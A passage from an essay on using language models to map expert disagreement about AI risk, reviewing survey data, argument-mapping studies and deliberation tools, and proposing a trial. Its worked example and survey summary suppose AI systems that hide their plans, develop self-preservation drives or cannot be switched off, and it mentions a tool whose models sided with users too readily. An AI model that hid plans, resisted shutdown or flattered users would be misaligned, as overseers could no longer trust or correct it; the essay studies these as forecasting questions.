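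The two methods picked out mostly different people. People who considered themselves in the minority often said fairly ordinary things, but with less confidence, and the researchers suggest that this made them easier to overlook. If the same is true of experts, a map could under-represent the experts who are most open about their uncertainty. The evidence for this is indirect, because the participants were members of the public writing short answers, and the AI question was about everyday life.

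Similar-looking summaries can differ in which minority opinions they include, according to research cited in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026). One remedy is to have the model measure how common each opinion is before it writes the summary, but this works less reliably with smaller models.

Another remedy is to display a selection of people's own statements instead of a summary. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing them, including a rule that every large enough group with a shared view must have at least one statement it approves of. Under the usual version of this rule, if 1,000 people take part and there is room for ten statements, a group of 100 is large enough. This protects sizeable minorities, but not an argument that only one expert has thought of, even if it could change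 everybody's mind.

### Whole outlooks and tacit judgement

A map could avoid all these errors and still miss the reason people disagree. Experts may differ in their whole outlook, or rely on judgement they can't put into words. An engineer who has spent twenty years fixing software may feel that AI takeover stories have too many steps that would go wrong in practice. If someone asks for a premise, the engineer will probably come up with one, but refuting it may not change the feeling.

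The answers to Field's survey form two clusters, which offer some evidence about respondents' outlooks. Of the 111 respondents, 66% were academics and 16% worked in industry. People who thought AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn an AI off, which together make up the "controllable tool" outlook. The "uncontrollable agent" outlook consists of the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

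These are groups of beliefs, though, not two camps of experts. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also combined the outlooks. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both.

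Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. A third of respondents knew the alignment problem only by name or not at all, and the same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence. Another 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which Field's abstract mistakenly describes as the share who had heard of it. Among respondents who were at least fairly familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

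This may be partly because people who are already worried read more about safety. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts. Participants' opinions hardly changed, even though three of the texts warned about the dangers of technology. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had two months and could explain the other side's arguments well, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

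If beliefs are connected, looking for a single crux can be misleading. For example, an imaginary researcher is 90% confident that advanced AI will be a controllable tool rather than an uncontrollable agent, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% if it is a tool and 30% if it is an agent. Two discoveries could change this researcher's mind. One is that people can't switch off a misbehaving AI, which has a 1% chance of being true if AI is a tool and 70% if it is an agent. The other is that AIs hide their plans, which has chances of 5% and 80%. The two discoveries are independent given either outlook.

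| What the researcher learns | Confidence that AI is a tool | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 3.9% |
| People can't switch it off | 11% | 26.7% |
| AIs hide their plans | 36% | 19.6% |
| Both | 1% | 29.8% |

Either discovery would be a crux between this researcher and someone who already believes it. The discovery about hidden plans raises the estimate by about 16 points on its own, but by only 3 after the discovery about the off switch. Both work by changing the same outlook, so neither is the single crux. A tool that changes one probability and keeps the others fixed would not show this, and a fixed tree has no node for the outlook unless its designers thought to add one.

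Field's correlations can't show whether real experts reason like this, because people may simply have picked up a set of opinions from their colleagues.

At least part of an outlook can go on a map as a claim. Field cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which considers the limits of very advanced AI. A map could include the question of whether experience with today's systems is a good guide to much more capable ones. Tacit judgement is harder to map, but conditional forecasts can help, because people can say how much a discovery would change their view without being able to say why. In the adversarial collaboration, though, participants sometimes changed such forecasts a great deal after more thought.

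### Asking the people on the map

A partial map can still be useful if the people it describes can correct it. They would need to see the whole reasoning chain, with the quotation behind each claim, because it is easy to approve a vague label such as "sceptical about loss of control". For each claim, the map-maker could ask whether they said it, how confident they are in it, and whether their conclusion would change if it were false. They should also be able to add anything missing. If the map names a crux between two people, both need to accept the wording.

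Some people will approve whatever they see, so the map-maker should plant a few errors and reveal them afterwards. If someone catches seven of ten planted errors, they have probably missed about 30% of the real ones too. If they also corrected 14 real errors, about six probably remain.

The map-maker should record corrections separately from changes of mind. An expert who spoke to a podcaster in 2019 may accept that the map reports their view accurately but no longer hold that view. A public figure might also want to soften an old remark that the map reports correctly. Keeping the original quotation beside the new answer would let readers see whether the map was wrong or the speaker revised the statement.

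This would take time that experts may not have, so it makes sense to start with the claims that affect the conclusion most. It also can't reveal reasons the experts don't know. But they could mark any conclusion they can't fully explain, so that readers know refuting the listed premises might not change the conclusion.

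## What changes when people use the maps

Suppose Vera and Tomas read an accurate map of their dispute. Vera might then be able to explain why Tomas expects people to keep control of AI. They might pick a better question to investigate. One of them might change their estimate, or their estimates might move closer together. Each of these benefits needs its own measure, because a map can bring any of them without the others. For example, Vera could understand Tomas's view perfectly and still keep her estimate at 38%.

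| Benefit | Suitable measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding an opponent | Readers state the opponent's view, and opponents judge the statement | Readers may repeat phrases they don't understand |
| Choosing what to research | Value of information of the questions that readers choose | It relies on conditional forecasts, which can be unstable |
| Changing one's own belief | Accuracy of forecasts before and after, on related questions that resolve soon | Skill on short-term questions may not carry over to 2100 |
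| Reaching agreement | The gap between forecasts, or a joint statement that both sides endorse | People may endorse a statement because it is vague |

Researchers have mostly tested ordinary argument maps, and mostly on students. The study closest to AI risk used the question "can computers think?" None of these studies gave a crux map to AI risk experts or to people who follow the AI risk debate.

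### Understanding the other side

Maps help people remember an argument, at least for a short time. In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2010), 400 undergraduates had ten minutes to study the arguments about whether computers can think, either as a map or as text. Those with the map remembered more but did no better on a comprehension test.

In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) followed this up with experiments. They randomly assigned students to a map or a text, then asked them to fill in missing reasons and objections. The first two rows of the table come from 131 students who studied the question about computers. The other rows come from 286 students who studied whether aggression has a biological cause; 199 of them returned a week later. The last column, calculated from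 the published averages, shows the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Material and test | Text | Map | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 claims, in a lecture hall, tested at once (out of 28) | 5.8 | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| 30 claims, studying alone, tested at once (out of 28) | 4.3 | 6.2 | 0.57 |
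| 30 claims, tested at once (out of 24) | 7.8 | 10.8 | 0.76 |
| 30 claims, a week later (out of 24) | 6.3 | 7.6 | 0.33 |
| 50 claims, tested at once (out of 24) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 0.34 |
| 50 claims, a week later (out of 24) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.03 |

After a week, the difference between map and text was no longer statistically significant. Students also remembered less from the 50-claim versions in either format, so a map of the whole AI risk debate may be hard to remember.

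The comprehension results are hard to interpret. In the 2013 study, students judged whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the conclusion, so guessing would score 6 on average. All the groups averaged between 6.5 and 7.5, and the map readers did slightly worse. If most students were guessing, the test couldn't have detected much benefit from the maps.

People may also prefer a map to plain text even when it doesn't help them more. *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (Mardah, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023) compared an interactive map with plain text on 25 people. More of them liked the map, and it felt like less work, but they remembered about as much with either format and changed their decisions to a similar degree.

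Studies of courses that teach students to draw maps themselves report larger gains. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) gives a preliminary analysis of 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. The students' critical thinking improved by about 0.7 standard deviations, or 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. Van Gelder compares this with about 0.11 for an ordinary semester at university and 0.34 for college teaching of critical thinking in general. A later meta-analysis that also covers schoolchildren puts the effect of teaching critical thinking at 0.30, according to Clearing House Unterricht (2023). But van Gelder helped develop the mapping method, the comparison figures come from separate studies, and he acknowledges that nobody had run a large randomised trial.

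*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week mapping seminar with a control group of 56 who didn't. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test at the start and end. The seminar students improved by 2.6 correct answers and the control group by 0.5, an effect size of 0.71. A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also scored 15 essays by seminar students higher than 44 essays from a lecture course (effect size 0.87), partly because the seminar students' essays presented the arguments more accurately.

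These results are impressive, but the students weren't assigned at random, and the control group had no comparable training in analysing arguments, so good teaching and practice may account for much of the gain. Cullen and colleagues also report that in other recent studies, the effect of mapping courses was a third as large on the law school questions as on the test that most earlier mapping research had used. Some of van Gelder's 0.7 may therefore depend on the choice of test. In the wider literature, 34 of the 45 studies reviewed in *Charting the field* (2025) were quasi-experiments, which usually lack random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

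Even if mapping courses work as well as they seem to, they are weak evidence about whether maps drawn by a language model improve readers' reasoning. The Princeton students spent about five and a half hours a week on mapping exercises, in addition to the seminar, and their instructors rarely explained the readings because they wanted students to work out the arguments themselves. A tool that draws the map saves the reader that work, which may be what improved the students' reasoning. One compromise, similar to the Princeton course's first exercises, would be to leave some boxes empty for the reader to fill in before seeing the answers.

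Two tools from 2026 have people argue with a language model instead of only reading its output. One of them, *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), puts one person in a discussion with two language models while a third moderates. A fourth keeps a running summary, lists of agreements and open questions, and an argument map. Twelve people tried the tool, and all agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives, though one complained that the models seemed to side with the user too readily. The study had no comparison group and didn't test what participants had learned, and Turkstra and colleagues say the tool needs a more rigorous evaluation. Its map would also be a weak guide to cruxes, because the prompt specifies claims and supporting premises but doesn't mention objections.

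The second tool, CONSIDER, is a prototype chatbot for heated moral subjects such as abortion and immigration. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe how it works:

1. The user states a belief, the reasons for it and how strongly they hold it. A model summarises this, and the user confirms or corrects the summary.
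2. Another model writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including their values and main claims. The profile stays fixed, so that the opponent doesn't drift towards the user's way of putting things.
3. A third model argues from that profile and tries to establish whether the dispute is about facts or values.
4. The user receives an analysis of where the two sides agree, where they disagree and where they might agree on something they didn't discuss.

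Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and helped to identify its risks, but the paper presents a design and reports no measurements of its effects on users. In a debate about AI risk, the fixed profile could keep the simulated opponent from giving in too easily. The opponent would still be generated by a model and would have the same gaps as other simulated sceptics.

In *Bridging the Divide*, Willis (2026) argues that such tools let people rehearse arguments and explore opposing views without the social consequences of doing so in front of others. That might well appeal to someone at an AI company who privately doubts the company's position. It would take a trial to find out whether people who rehearse this way go on to understand real opponents better.

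### Choosing what to research

There is much less evidence about whether maps help people decide what to investigate. *Charting the field* sorts its 45 studies by purpose. In 21, students used maps to plan essays or understand readings, and in 18 they used them to learn reasoning and argument. Two concerned building knowledge, and the other four mostly covered specialised uses such as medical diagnosis. CruxBench doesn't provide this evidence, because its forecasters were language models and didn't choose the questions.

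In a fairly simple test, researchers would read either a map or a prose summary and then divide an imaginary budget among twenty possible studies. Specialists from both sides, who wouldn't know what each researcher had read, would say how much each study's result would change their own forecasts. If the map helped, the researchers who read it would put more of their budget into the studies that would change those forecasts most.

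### Changing beliefs and reaching agreement

A clear diagram may make people a little more receptive to an argument they dislike. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma recruited Americans and Canadians online and showed them an argument for a wall along the US-Mexico border, either as a map or as prose with the same content. Opponents of the wall found the argument more intelligent as a map than as prose, with an effect of 0.63. Their support for the wall rose by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale after the map, compared with 0.06 after the prose.

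The change in support was small, and the confidence interval for the difference between map and prose extended to zero. This was a pilot study with several outcomes and subgroups, so some of its findings may be due to chance. The study also presented only one side's case, whereas a crux map shows both. In the adversarial collaboration, people who heard both sides for two months hardly changed their forecasts.

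Even a large shift in belief can be hard to interpret. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues give the example of someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after talking to an AI. This person may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to a source that sounds authoritative. Several earlier studies counted such moves towards the middle as success. That would be a strange standard for AI risk, because if the true probability of catastrophe is 1% or 60%, a map that moves everyone to 20% makes some people's beliefs less accurate.

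The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to produce agreement. Tessler and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2024, reporting that AI can help people find common ground. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe it as a system that drafts and revises a statement of a group's collective view while trying to preserve the minority's criticisms. Whether the group endorses the statement is a sensible measure of success for a citizens' assembly that has to make a recommendation.

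Agreement is a less suitable measure for a crux map. Vera and Tomas could both endorse the statement "Developers should make sure they can switch an AI off before they release it", but their agreement would hide the gap between her 20% and his 95%. Some cruxes are also divergent, meaning that settling them would push people further apart. ArgsBase and CONSIDER have goals other than agreement. ArgsBase is meant to bring out different perspectives, and CONSIDER is meant to help users understand their own values and how those values differ from an opponent's.

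### Possible harms

To test whether a tidy diagram could make a weak argument look strong, Cullen and Sharma rearranged the claims in their map until it no longer contained an argument. Readers of the jumbled map responded much like readers of the prose, so people weren't simply impressed by the diagram's appearance. This is reassuring, but a jumbled map is easier to spot than a coherent map that puts a claim under the wrong person's name, as Talk to the City did with Grace.

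A second worry is that readers will focus on whatever the software could easily extract. The memory experiments give some indirect support for this. If people remember more of what is on a map, they will presumably remember its mistakes better too, and they can't remember an argument it left out. Users may also adopt the tool's vocabulary. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call a related risk "belief offloading", in which people come to rely on the AI to form and maintain their views. They think the risk is greatest when the model summarises the user's own position, and say that nobody yet knows how common it is in everyday use of chatbots. A researcher could measure the effect of omissions by removing one important argument from a map and comparing how often its readers and readers of the full map mention that argument afterwards.

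Sorting people into camps could also harden their positions. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes hold a belief more firmly after hearing arguments against it, especially if the belief is part of their identity. A map that labels its two columns "doomers" and "sceptics" could make an ordinary disagreement about evidence feel like a matter of loyalty. The border wall study found no such hardening among the wall's opponents, but its map didn't assign anybody to a camp. Field's survey also suggests that many AI experts don't fit neatly into one. Until someone compares maps with and without the labels, it seems wise to show positions on individual claims without naming the two sides.

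### A feasible trial

The most useful first trial would test whether a crux map helps readers understand both sides better than prose does. The readers could be graduate students in computing or public policy who haven't studied the debate. Members of both sides would first approve a map and a prose summary of one dispute, with the same claims and the same number of words. The two would then be similarly faithful to each side's views, so the trial would mostly test the format.

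One group would study the map for 15 minutes, a second would study the prose, and a third would read nothing. Without looking back at the material, everyone would write a paragraph stating each side's view and name the claim that, if settled, would most change that side's conclusion. Members of that side would rate each answer from 1 to 7 without knowing what the writer had read. The organisers would mix in some paragraphs by real members of the side to show what a good score looks like. The third group's scores would show how well people can do from general knowledge. Together, these two benchmarks would show whether the test was too hard or too easy, which was the problem with the comprehension test in the memory experiments.

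Each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. An effect of 0.5 would require 64 per group, or 192 in all, and an effect of 0.3 would require nearly 180 per group. The 192 readers would give 384 pairs of answers, one per reader for each side. If three judges rated each pair, at two minutes per rating, the judging would take about 38 hours in total, or under two hours each for 24 judges, a small fraction of the time the adversarial collaboration took.

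If the map group scored higher, the map would have conveyed the two positions better than prose did. The organisers should ask for the paragraphs again a week later. If the advantage had disappeared by then, that would suggest the map was mainly a memory aid, which could still be useful to someone preparing for a meeting.

If the map and prose groups scored about the same and both clearly beat the third group, a good summary would probably be enough, although a trial of this size could miss a small difference. If neither beat the third group, the material or the test would be at fault, and we would learn little about maps. If the prose group scored higher than the map group, that would suggest the boxes had made the links between claims harder to follow. The map group might also name the cruxes better but describe the views worse, and a tool should then show the map beside the prose.

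The organisers could also ask each reader to forecast the chance of catastrophe before and after reading. If forecasts changed in the map group but its paragraphs were no better, the readers had probably deferred to the diagram. The map would still have worked if the paragraphs improved and the forecasts did not change, because people can understand an argument well and have good reasons to reject it.
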